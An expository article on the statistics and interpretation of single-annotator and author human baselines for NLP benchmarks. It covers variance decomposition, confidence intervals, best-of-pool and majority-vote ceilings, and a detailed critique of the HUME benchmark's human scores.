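# Single-Annotator Human Baselines for Language Tasks

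## What a human baseline is and what it may be asked to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, or items, that researchers use to measure AI systems. Each item has a reference label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and a model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the label. A human baseline is the score of one or more people on the same benchmark. Researchers report it because a model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are for people. An accuracy of 80% is poor on questions that any adult gets right but impressive on questions that most specialists get wrong.

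SuperGLUE is a collection of ten English tasks. In one of them, Word in Context, the test-taker reads two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. In one item, a senator receives severe criticism from an opponent, and a politician receives public criticism for a controversial stance. Most readers would probably say the meaning is the same, but the reference label is "false". Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) list this item among the errors and ambiguous items they found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of human baselines in natural language understanding (NLU).

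Annotators are the people who label or answer items. Many are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay per task. Others are students, hired experts or the researchers themselves. A single-annotator baseline comes from one person who answered every item. It is called an author baseline if that person is also one of the benchmark paper's authors.

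Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Among the papers that reviewers coded for *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 146 present one and 305 do not.

### Why authors sit their own tests

The most obvious reason is money. An author who takes the test needs no contract, and no monitoring either. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, hired biologists and required a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and two years of Python. Each had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for every task finished. At that rate, ten people on each of 100 tasks would cost $200,000. *ABC-Bench* also used screenshots and compared submissions with AI answers to make sure that nobody was passing the work to a chatbot.

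Some tasks also require skills that few people have. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured people on tasks built for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. Two annotators did the English tasks, but each task in Arabic, Russian, Danish or Norwegian had a single annotator who knew the language. The human score of 95.0 on Arabic sentiment, against 77.5 for the best model, is therefore one person's score on a few dozen examples.

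Another reason to use the author as the annotator is to keep the test items secret. A model trained on the test items may recall the answers, so Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend private test sets. Philip keeps the questions in *Simple Bench*, a test of common-sense reasoning with trick questions, fully private for the same reason. Each outside annotator could leak the questions, whereas the author has already seen them. But this familiarity is also the main worry about author baselines, since the author knows what each question is meant to test.

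### Five things that go by the name "human performance"

| Quantity | What it is | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whether anyone can do the task at all | One person's success |
| Average competence | The mean score that a stated population would get under stated conditions | Scores from a representative sample of that population, under those conditions |
| Best-person ceiling | The score of the best individual in a stated pool | A separate score for everyone in the pool, on comparable items |
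| Group vote | The score of the answers that most members of a group choose | Several people's independent answers to every item |
| Label ceiling | The highest score that errors and ambiguity in the reference labels allow | A recheck of the labels |

Take an invented case. The author of a benchmark of 100 questions sits the test and answers 85 correctly.

An author who answers 85 of 100 benchmark questions correctly has demonstrated feasibility: a person can reach 85 on those questions, and a later annotator's lower score doesn't change that. The result holds only for these 100 questions. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to people. The score also doesn't show that anyone can answer the 15 questions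 the author missed, which may be beyond everyone. If each question has four options, some of the 85 correct answers are probably lucky guesses. For example, an author who knew 80 answers and guessed the other 20 would expect to score 85.

Feasibility matters most when models do badly. In the coding benchmark ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program using its documentation and the ability to run it, without reading its code. The model succeeds only if its version passes every hidden test. Leading models failed almost completely, and the forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* offers a reason that has little to do with ability. The hidden tests for seqtk, a computational biology tool, cover two commands that the documentation never mentions. One reader of the post asked how people fare, since a zero for models means little if people score zero too. A single programmer who rebuilt seqtk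 from the same materials would show that the task is feasible. The existence of the original program shows that someone could write it, but not that anyone could work out what to write from those materials.

Designers of benchmarks for AI agents have relied on this kind of check, wanting a person to be able to complete each task alone and without hints. Verifying a three-week task this way takes somebody three weeks, so the check becomes impractical as models take on longer work. A weaker possibility proof would let the person work with the latest AI models. Success would still show that the task is possible, but the result could not also serve as a human score to compare models with, because the person had a model's help.

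A feasibility demonstration does not produce a percentage score, and assigning it one can cause confusion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes a chart that sets the human baseline at 100% for TheAgentCompany, a set of workplace tasks for AI agents, because people routinely perform such tasks. The same chart has a similar-looking human bar of 92% for another benchmark, GAIA, but that figure comes from reported results.

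Feasibility and success rate can differ widely, as they do on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract reasoning games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested 458 members of the public, dropped or revised games that proved too hard, and ended with a set in which at least two people had beaten each game. It describes this set as 100% solvable by humans, which is correct as a claim about feasibility. However, its table for the 25 public games adds up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. On one game, 2 of 14 players succeeded.

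### What the author's 85 leaves open

Average competence on the invented benchmark could be 60, if the author is unusually good at such questions, or 92, if the author was tired. Telling these cases apart requires scores from a sample of people, for reasons the next section explains in terms of variance. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model.

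Few human baselines come close to showing how well a population would do. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark of fine-grained tasks in Chinese, English and Korean, bases its estimate of "general human competency" on three university-educated native speakers per language. Its statistical test addresses whether 200 items can represent 1,000, but not whether three people can represent a population. *StateSight* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, states that its convenience sample of thirty adults tests whether people can make sense of the questions, not how well the population would do. This more modest purpose seems right, since thirty people are plenty for checking that questions make sense but, unless they were sampled at random, a doubtful basis for estimating a population's performance.

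*Simple Bench* has two human figures that are easy to confuse. Philip writes that English speakers, including "smart highschoolers", can score above 90%. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page gives a provisional baseline of 83.7%, from nine people who answered some of the questions. Both may well be true, because the higher figure describes what some people can score and the lower one is an average.

There is a neat formal version of the problem in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021). For $K$ annotators, write $\ell_i$ for the answer of annotator $i$ and $\ell_\star$ for the true answer, which may differ from the reference label. Average accuracy is then

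$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_\star).$$

Nobody observes $\ell_\star$, but agreement between annotators puts a limit on this average. If one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}.$$

An upper limit on annotators' average accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree. For two annotators who agree on 80% of items, the limit is about 95%. With a single annotator, the only term in the calculation is that person's agreement with themselves, which is always 1, so the limit is 100%. The method therefore needs at least two annotators to give a useful limit.

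The words "under stated conditions" in the definition of average competence also matter. Earlier research had found language models worse than people at understanding short English sentences. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* repeated the test but stopped some participants from rereading. Their accuracy fell to 73%, below GPT-4's 81%. An author working at a desk has no time limit and can reread freely, so they are working under the easier condition.

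The example shows only that the best-person ceiling is at least 85 for any pool that includes the author. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) nonetheless describes dataset creators adding "expert" scores as a ceiling, typically by testing researchers who worked on the dataset. Calling such a person the best available is a guess until others take the test. For MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, a 2026 analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two single-person scores, 40% for a computer science PhD student and 90% for a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If only the student had taken the test, 40% might have been mistaken for the human limit. Even a large sample leaves the maximum uncertain, and Burnell and colleagues note that its margin of error is hard to estimate.

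A group vote needs several answers to each question, and the author has supplied one, so the 85 gives no vote to count.

The author's answers do give some evidence about the label ceiling. On 15 questions, they disagree with the reference labels. Each disagreement may be the author's mistake, a wrong label, or a question with two defensible answers, like the one about criticism. Suppose a recheck finds that 10 of those 15 labels are wrong and all the other labels are right. Then a flawless test-taker would score 90, and a model that scores 97 must have matched at least 7 wrong labels. Without the recheck, 15 mistakes by the author would look the same as 15 wrong labels, since either would produce a score of 85. If the author also wrote the labels, the 85 agreements are weaker evidence, because the same misreading can affect both the answers and the labels.

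### Why "superhuman" depends on the choice

Suppose a model scores 88 on the invented benchmark, beating the author. Suppose also that the average adult would score 70, the best of fifty adults 94, and a vote among the fifty 91. The model is then far above the average adult but below both the vote and the best person. People who agree on all these scores can still disagree about whether the model is superhuman.

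Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 human annotators and more than 40 model configurations to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment refers to several people, to one unspecified person or to one particular person. The best model scored 94.5%. The majority vote of the annotators scored 86.2%, the better half of them averaged 78.5%, and the best single annotator scored 95.7%. Each annotator judged 48 comments, so one comment is worth about two points, more than the 1.2-point gap between the best annotator and the best model. The figures also imply that at least half of the annotators scored 78.5% or lower. A paper with a single annotator, drawn at random from this pool, would more likely than not have reported a human score at least 16 points below the model's, but it could also have drawn an annotator who scored above the model.

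Training can change the human score just as much. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) gives three estimates of human performance on one benchmark. The majority vote of untrained annotators scored 81.0% on 20 items. After training, individual annotators averaged 90.2% on 100 items. In the formal annotation round, annotators' first answers matched the final, corrected labels 96.7% of the time. A model that scored 88% would be above the first estimate and below the other two.

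Declerck and colleagues contrast chess, where IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with language research, where the human side of the comparison is often vague. Leaderboards list scores computed in different ways as human performance. Most SuperGLUE tasks use a majority vote, while Word in Context averages four annotators' scores. SQuAD1.1, a reading comprehension test, took one worker's answer to each question as the human answer and scored it against the other workers' answers.

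## What one person's score can and cannot tell us statistically

The author in the invented example would probably not have scored exactly 85 on a different set of 100 questions of the same kind, and neither would a colleague on the same 100 questions. A margin of error for average competence has to allow for variation between questions and between people, but one person's answers carry information only about the variation between questions.

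Generalizability theory, a body of statistics from educational testing, keeps the two apart. The simplest version of its model appears in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* (2026). In slightly different notation, the score of person $p$ on item $i$ is

$$X_{pi} = \mu + a_p + b_i + e_{pi}.$$

On most benchmarks $X_{pi}$ is 100 points for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overall mean $\mu$ is the average over everyone in the population and every item of this kind, which is the average competence defined earlier. The person effect $a_p$ is how far this person's long-run average lies above or below $\mu$. The item effect $b_i$ is how much easier or harder this item is than the average item. The remainder $e_{pi}$ covers anything specific to this person's answer to this item, such as a lucky guess, a slip or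 a rare word the person happens to know.

A human baseline averages these scores over $P$ people and $N$ items. If everyone answers the same items, the baseline equals $\mu$ plus the average of $P$ person effects, the average of $N$ item effects and the average of $PN$ remainders. The model treats all of these as independent random draws, and averaging $k$ independent draws divides their variance by $k$. The variance of the baseline is therefore

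$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}{PN}.$$

The person and item terms reflect chance in who took the test and in which questions the benchmark contains. Only adding people reduces the person term, and only adding questions reduces the item term. Adding either reduces the remainder term. With a single annotator, $P = 1$, so the full between-person variance stays in the baseline however long the test is.

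A single annotator also gives no way to estimate that variance. The usual estimate is the sum of squared differences between each person's score and the group's mean, divided by $P - 1$. With one person, both the sum and $P - 1$ are zero, so the estimate is undefined.

### The margin around 85 out of 100

For the author's own accuracy, the standard tool is the Wilson interval. With an observed proportion $\hat p$, $N$ items and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

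$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}.$$

For 85 correct out of 100, the interval is about 77% to 91%. If the author kept answering questions of this kind indefinitely, their accuracy would plausibly settle in that range, but the interval doesn't show how well other people would do. It covers the item term and the remainder term together, because with one answer per item nobody can tell a hard question from a careless mistake.

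To generalize from the author's score to the population, we have to assume how much true accuracy varies between people. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. A single answer with an 85% chance of being correct has a variance of $0.85 \times 0.15$, or 1,275 in squared points. Subtracting the 25 due to differences between people leaves 1,250 for items and remainder, which averaging over 100 items reduces to 12.5. Adding back the 25 gives a total variance of 37.5 and a standard error of about 6.1 points, so the 95% margin is about plus or minus 12 points. With 1,000 items the margin is still about 10 points, and with unlimited items it would be 9.8.

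The table compares ways of collecting answers, assuming that everyone in a given row answers the same items. It splits the 1,250 into 400 for items and 850 for the remainder, figures that are invented but not unrealistic.

| People | Items | Answers collected | Person term | Item term | Remainder term | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 4 | 8.5 | ±12.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.85 | ±10.0 |
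| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.85 | ±5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.85 | ±12.6 |

An author who has answered 100 questions gains two points of precision by answering 900 more. Having nine colleagues answer the original 100 instead takes the same number of extra answers and gains almost seven points. Giving each of the ten people a different 100 questions would do better still, with an uncertainty of about ±3.8, because the baseline would then draw on 1,000 items as well as ten people. But a hundred people answering the same ten questions would do slightly worse than the author alone, because ten questions are too small a sample of the task.

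This calculation depends on the assumed standard deviation of 5 points between people. If it were 2 points, the margin for one person on 100 items would be about 8 points. If it were 10, the margin would be about 21 points and the top of the range would exceed 100%, so a symmetric margin is only a rough guide near the top of the scale. We can't tell from the author's answers alone which standard deviation is right.

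A second annotator makes it possible to estimate the spread, but only very imprecisely. If the second person scores 79, the estimated standard deviation is 4.2 points. Assuming true accuracies follow a bell curve, and even ignoring noise from the items, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 2 points to more than 100, so it has no useful upper limit. With ten people whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, the interval would run from 3.4 to 9.1. *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability* cites the measurement theorist Robert Brennan, who called this kind of uncertainty the "Achilles heel" of the theory.

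### The author is not a random draw

The formula assumes that the annotator was chosen at random from the population, but authors who serve as annotators choose themselves. If people in an author's position tend to score $\beta$ points above the population mean, an author baseline estimates $\mu + \beta$ rather than $\mu$. Adding more items or more authors doesn't remove $\beta$. Ten co-authors who all helped to write the questions would give a narrow margin of error, but the estimate would still be too high by $\beta$.

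Knowing how the items were made raises $\beta$. An author may remember some of the answers, and even one who remembers none knows which kinds of wrong option the benchmark uses and roughly how often each label occurs. If a test has trick questions, they are much easier for someone who knows to expect them.

Other factors lower $\beta$. An author gives the thousandth item less attention than the tenth, and a paid worker who answers fifty items never gets that far. An author can also lack a skill that the task needs, such as when a machine learning researcher has to sort dengue and stochastic physics papers by subject. So the common assumption that an author baseline errs on the high side seems reasonable for short tests that the author wrote, but it isn't safe in general.

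Psychologists face a milder form of this problem because they rely on undergraduates as subjects. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* quotes a warning by the statistician Hanin that "arbitrarily small deviations from the random sampling assumption can have arbitrarily large effects". This describes the worst case, and most deviations do less damage. But using an author as the only annotator is a large deviation, and the author's score alone can't show the size of $\beta$ or even its sign. Estimating $\beta$ requires scores from other people on the same items. For example, the paper that introduced SWAG, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, reports scores from both an expert and crowd workers.

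### Comparing the author and the model on the same items

The 85 is often used to judge whether a model beats this author. This comparison is less affected by luck in the choice of questions than the 85 itself, because both can answer the same questions and a hard set lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out. Similarly, *Medical education assessment* explains that the general difficulty of the items counts as error when an examiner wants students' absolute scores, but not when the examiner only wants to rank students who sat the same test.

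Take the invented model that scored 88 against the author's 85. Suppose that both were right on 80 questions and both wrong on 7, that only the author was right on 5, and that only the model was right on 8. The 87 questions on which they did equally well carry no information about who is better. The 3-point difference rests on the other 13, and its margin is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{13 - (8-5)^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.070,$$

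or 7 points. If the author and the model had answered two separate sets of 100 questions, the margin would have been 9.5. Even 7 points is too wide to establish a lead of 3. On 1,000 questions with the same proportions, the margin would fall to 2.2 points, and the model's lead over the author would be fairly secure.

The model's lead would still be a lead over one person. Pairing doesn't cancel the person effect, which is the difference between the author's true accuracy and the population mean, because it affects only the author's score. If the model's true accuracy is 88% and people's true accuracies are normally distributed with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly 27% of people would beat the model in the long run. Better pairing and longer tests make the comparison with the author more precise without changing that 27%.

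### HUME's single-annotator scores

HUME, which El Assadi and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, illustrates these problems well with real data because it reports an interval for every score. It takes 16 datasets from MTEB, a large collection of tests for embedding models. Some datasets exist in several languages, which makes 26 combinations of task and language. The tasks involve classifying texts, grouping them by topic, ranking documents by relevance to a query, and rating how similar two texts are. The researchers chose breadth over depth, so each combination has only 20 to 50 items.

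The annotators were three co-authors, all men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology and had native or near-native command of the languages. Two annotators did each of the English tasks, which make up 16 of the 26 combinations, and one annotator did each of the other 10. Author bias is less of a worry here than usual, because other researchers had built most of the datasets and the annotators couldn't see the reference labels or the models' answers. One clear exception is the Wikipedia dataset for document ranking, which supplies two of the ten single-annotator results and comes from a 2025 paper that four of HUME's five authors helped write. The annotators were not specialists, and El Assadi and colleagues expect that experts would have done better on technical tasks.

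On average, humans scored 77.6% and the best of 13 embedding models scored 80.1%. Humans came fourth, a tenth of a point ahead of the fifth-place model. The table below shows the ten single-annotator results, with intervals as the paper reports them. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which nine language models followed the same instructions as the human annotators.

| Task | Language | Items | Human | Reported 95% interval | Best embedding model | Best language model |
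|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Arabic | 40 | 95.0 | 83.5–98.6 | 77.5 | 95.0 |
| Sentiment | Norwegian | 40 | 85.0 | 70.9–92.9 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
| Sentiment | Russian | 40 | 92.5 | 80.1–97.4 | 81.3 | 92.5 |
| Topic grouping | Arabic | 30 | 76.0 | 58.4–87.8 | 78.8 | not tested |
| Topic grouping | Danish | 30 | 62.7 | 44.9–77.6 | 76.0 | not tested |
| Topic grouping | Russian | 30 | 68.1 | 50.2–81.9 | 77.7 | not tested |
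| Document ranking | Danish | 30 | 91.4 | 76.2–97.3 | 95.0 | 85.8 |
| Document ranking | Norwegian | 30 | 89.8 | 74.1–96.4 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| News similarity | Arabic | 30 | 67.6 | 41.7–83.3 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| News similarity | Russian | 30 | 58.7 | 28.8–78.2 | 69.5 | 78.6 |

The paper's headline finding about languages is that humans beat the best embedding model on 29% of "multilingual" tasks and on none of the English-only ones. The 29% is 4 out of 14 combinations, and the 14 include the English portions of the multilingual datasets. Humans won 4 of the 10 non-English combinations (40%) and none of the 16 English ones.

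El Assadi and colleagues attribute the human wins to cultural and contextual knowledge that the models lack. That may be right, but the design can't separate it from a simpler explanation, that the annotators themselves differ. Each non-English language has its own annotator, or at least a different set of annotators from English, so comparing languages also means comparing different people. The 67% win rate that the paper reports for Arabic is two wins on three tasks, each annotated by one person, and quite possibly the same person each time, since the whole study had three annotators.

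The sentiment intervals are Wilson intervals on 40 items. They show how the same annotator might have scored on another 40 texts, but they don't account for how another Arabic speaker might have scored on the same ones. The similarity intervals use a formula for correlations but have the same limitation. The intervals for topic grouping and document ranking with one annotator match what the Wilson formula gives for 30 right-or-wrong answers, although the scores for these tasks are not proportions of right answers.

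For English tasks with two annotators, the intervals for grouping and ranking instead run from one annotator's score to the other's. These intervals tend to be too narrow, though El Assadi and colleagues call them a conservative bound. If two people are drawn at random from a population, the population's median score has only a 50% chance of lying between theirs, and the range also ignores the uncertainty from which items were chosen. On one ranking task with 20 queries, the "95% interval" is 83.6 to 86.8. The paper marks the best model's lead as statistically significant on 12 English combinations, 7 of which depend on a range of this kind.

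In the non-English tasks, only two differences fall outside the reported intervals, and both are human wins in Arabic. The news similarity difference is outside by less than a point, but the sentiment difference is more secure. This annotator would have to be 17.5 points above average for the average Arabic speaker to do no better than the best embedding model on sentiment, which is very unlikely if scores have the 5-point spread of the invented example. The Norwegian lead of 10 points is less secure, because it falls within the reported interval and an annotator is more likely to be 10 points above average than 17.5.

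People and models answered identical items, so a paired test was possible, but the paper instead checks whether the model's score lies inside the human interval, which treats the model's score as exact. The choice matters for Arabic sentiment, where the annotator got 38 of 40 texts right and the model got 31 (77.5%). These totals don't show whether the model also failed the two texts that the annotator got wrong. If it did, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.016. If it got both right, the p-value is 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

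The comparison is also lopsided because each task compares one or two people with the highest scorer among 13 models, and on 30 or 40 items the highest of 13 scores is partly luck. Humans beat the median model in 16 of the 26 combinations. The language models matched the Arabic and Russian annotators on sentiment and beat the Norwegian one, so of the four human wins, only Arabic news similarity remains a win against both kinds of model.

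HUME's English sentiment task suggests what a second annotator might have added in Arabic. The two English annotators had similar backgrounds and the same instructions, but they agreed on only 62.5% of the texts. Since the only options were positive and negative, one of them must have contradicted the reference label every time they disagreed, so their average accuracy can't have been above about 81%. The Arabic annotator's score of 95.0 can't be checked this way. Any Arabic speaker might score about the same, but one person's answers give no evidence of that.

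### Clark's argument, with people and items swapped

Psychologists have argued about the reverse of this problem for half a century. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a 1973 paper by the Stanford psychologist Herbert H. Clark, criticised the standard way of analysing experiments on language. A researcher who wanted to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs would show a few dozen words to many participants, then test whether the difference was larger than the variation between participants would explain. If it was, the researcher would draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

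Clark objected that the test supports conclusions about new participants reading the same words, but not about new words, because the analysis treats the words as fixed, as though they were all the nouns and verbs there are. A few unusually short nouns could produce the whole effect, and every new group of participants would reproduce it. Statisticians call a factor random if its values are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to generalise to. As *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains, the classical methods could handle only one random factor at a time, usually the participants. Researchers who accepted Clark's objection therefore ran one analysis across participants and another across items, and Clark recommended combining the two with a statistic called min F′.

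Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that a test across participants alone or items alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. The problem persists in brain imaging, where *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found studies with many participants but very few stimuli, whose effects looked much smaller once the analysis allowed for that. *The generalizability crisis* extends the criticism to tasks and research sites, which researchers also generalise over without treating them as samples.

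The studies Clark criticized tested many people on few words, whereas an author baseline tests one person on many items. The Wilson interval treats the items as a sample and the author as fixed, which is correct for a conclusion about the author. A paper that labels the row "human" commits Clark's fallacy with people instead of words, because it generalizes to other people from an interval that doesn't account for how they vary.

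Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark by the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters rarely pick words at random. They match the words across conditions, or rotate them so that each appears in every condition. Differences between words then largely cancel, and an analysis across participants is enough. Similarly, a single-annotator study could use the same person in both conditions. If an author scores 85 on one version of a benchmark and 70 on another, that is decent evidence that the second version is harder for people, because the author's general ability affects both scores. But this reasoning doesn't support a comparison between human and model, because the person's ability affects only one of the two scores.

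Forster and Dickinson also found that min F′ becomes very conservative when items differ little, or when the effect varies little from one participant to another. Guarding against a source of variation makes real effects harder to detect, with almost no benefit when that variation is tiny.

### When one observer is enough

Smith and Little (2018) start from a similar point in *Small is beautiful*, which defends experiments that study a few people very thoroughly. Their best examples are studies of one person. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how memory fades by testing only himself, and Gustav Fechner did most of his work on the relation between physical stimuli and sensation in the same way. Each man was both author and annotator, and knew exactly what the experiment was about. Their results have held up for more than a century. Smith and Little admit that these are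 the successes, and that many other single-person studies led nowhere.

Smith and Little's main evidence comes from vision science, where papers often report on two or three observers, frequently members of the laboratory. They see no sign there of the replication failures that have troubled social psychology. They quote the vision scientist John Ross's observation that with precise measurements "individual differences between observers tend to be small". In the variance formula, this means that $\sigma^2_{\text{person}}$ is close to zero, so one person is enough. If people's true accuracies on the invented benchmark had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 5, the author's score on 1,000 items would estimate the population mean to within about 3 points.

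Smith and Little also have a good argument against relying on averages. Suppose that each learner goes from ignorance to mastery in one jump, at a different moment. The average of their learning curves rises smoothly, so a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that each person learns gradually. A mean human score of 75 might likewise come from a population in which half the people score 95 and half score 55, whereas one careful annotator's score at least describes a real person's performance.

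But the defence probably does not cover many author baselines. Differences between observers are small partly because of the method. Vision scientists use practised observers, since people differ most when they are new to a task. They also often adjust the stimuli to each observer, for instance by setting an image's contrast at a fixed multiple of the faintest contrast that person can detect. This deliberately puts everyone at the same level of performance, so that the experiment can show how performance changes with conditions. Ebbinghaus's curve is likewise usually cited for its shape, not for the number of syllables he could remember. A human baseline, however, is supposed to measure the level itself, which the adjustment removes.

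Smith and Little count each participant as a separate repetition of the experiment, so three observers who show the same pattern are one result and two successful replications. By that count, a benchmark with one annotator has one result and no replications. Smith and Little also accept that questions about how a trait is distributed in a population require larger samples, and how well people do on a test is a question of that kind.

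A single-annotator baseline is defensible only if people differ very little on the task, in which case one competent annotator who answers enough items is nearly as good as a crowd. Reading clearly printed words aloud may be such a task for literate adults, but judging the sentiment of a press release probably isn't, based on HUME's evidence. One annotator's answers can't show how much people differ, so the evidence has to come from other people who have done the same task or a very similar one.

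## Three ceilings: the best person, the group vote and the reference labels

When people differ on a task, even a good estimate of their average accuracy doesn't show how much better a model could do. Researchers who want a human ceiling usually report the score of the best person or of a group vote, or they work out a limit from how often annotators agree.

### The best of how many?

Suppose again that people's true accuracies on the invented benchmark follow a bell curve with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 5. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of people whose accuracy is less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean. In a random pool of $n$ people, the chance that everyone falls below that point is $\Phi(z)^n$, which shrinks as the pool grows. The expected accuracy of the best person is

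$$85 + 5\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve. The integral is about 1.16 for 5 people, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100, which puts the best person at about 91, 93 and 98. A "best human" score therefore means very little without the size of the pool. A score of 93 is ordinary for the best of ten people and disappointing for the best of a hundred.

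*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with the best human attempt on each of eight research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts in total, but say only that at least two attempted each task. On the invented benchmark, the best of three people would score about 89 and the best of 24 about 95.

These figures are for true accuracy, but on a real test the top scorer has usually also been lucky. If ten people answer the same 100 questions, and the variances are those assumed in the previous section (25 between people, 850 for the remainder), their scores will have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points rather than 5. The top score will be about 94 on average, but the person who got it will have a true accuracy of about 92.

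Model leaderboards have the same problem. An estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) implies that luck adds about 1.1 points to the winning score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. Halving this inflation takes about four times as many tasks if the contestants are equally able, and fewer if their abilities differ. In the ten-person example, going from 100 to 400 questions cuts the winner's inflation from 2.3 points to 0.6.

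Even if everyone in a group guesses at random, the top scorer will usually beat chance. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) calculates the expected top score, which rises with the number of guessers and falls with the length of the test. The best of ten guessers would score about 58% on average on 100 yes-or-no questions, and about 67% on 20 questions.

Luck may also explain a good part of the 95.7% that Hartmann's best annotator scored on 48 comments. The better half of the annotators averaged 78.5%. If all 73 annotators had that true accuracy, the highest score among them would still average about 91%.

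### Why a vote helps, and when it doesn't

If $n$ annotators (an odd number) answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

One of SWAG's human scores combines the votes of five crowd workers. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.328, exactly four with probability 0.410, and exactly three with probability 0.205. The majority is therefore right 94% of the time. Voting works because three annotators rarely get the same question wrong.

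By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single annotator on questions that mislead most people. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

Real benchmarks mix both kinds of question, so people's errors tend to fall on the same questions. Suppose each annotator has a 95% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and a 35% chance on the rest. Average accuracy is still 80%, but the vote is right on almost all of the easier questions and only 24% of the harder ones, for a total of 81%. Four extra annotators add one point instead of fourteen. You can't tell from average accuracy alone which case applies.

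A vote can also do worse than its best member, as it did by more than nine points in Hartmann's study.

Scoring individuals against a majority vote inflates their agreement when their own votes count toward the majority. *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992) reports a test in which five judges saw 82 pairs of lines from an encyclopedia. Both lines in a pair contained the same ambiguous word, such as "antenna", and the judges decided whether it had the same sense in both. On average they matched the majority opinion 96.8% of the time, but each judge had cast one of the five votes that determined it. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, while a sixth coin would match it only 50% of the time. The inflation is small here because the judges were nearly unanimous, but it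 could be large on a contested task. The judges were the three authors and two colleagues.

### Natural Questions and its "super-annotator"

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) probably makes the most careful use of a group vote in language research. Each item in the benchmark is a real Google search query paired with a Wikipedia page. The test-taker has to find a long answer, usually a paragraph or table that contains the necessary information, and a short answer, usually a name or phrase inside it. Either may be missing, in which case the correct response is "no answer".

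People often disagree on this task without anyone being wrong. One question asks where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle. Of 25 annotators, 14 chose some version of "to the lungs": six marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Another six chose something more precise, such as a phrase about the pulmonary arteries, and five decided that the page had no adequate short answer.

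To study this variation, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations for each of 302 questions. Of the long answers annotators gave, 83% matched the most popular one for the same question. For short answers, the figure was 64%.

The scoring rule allows for disagreement between annotators. Each question in the development and test sets has five reference annotations. If at least two annotators found an answer, the test-taker must give an answer that matches at least one of theirs. Otherwise, the test-taker must respond "no answer". Precision is the share of the test-taker's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the test-taker answers correctly. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

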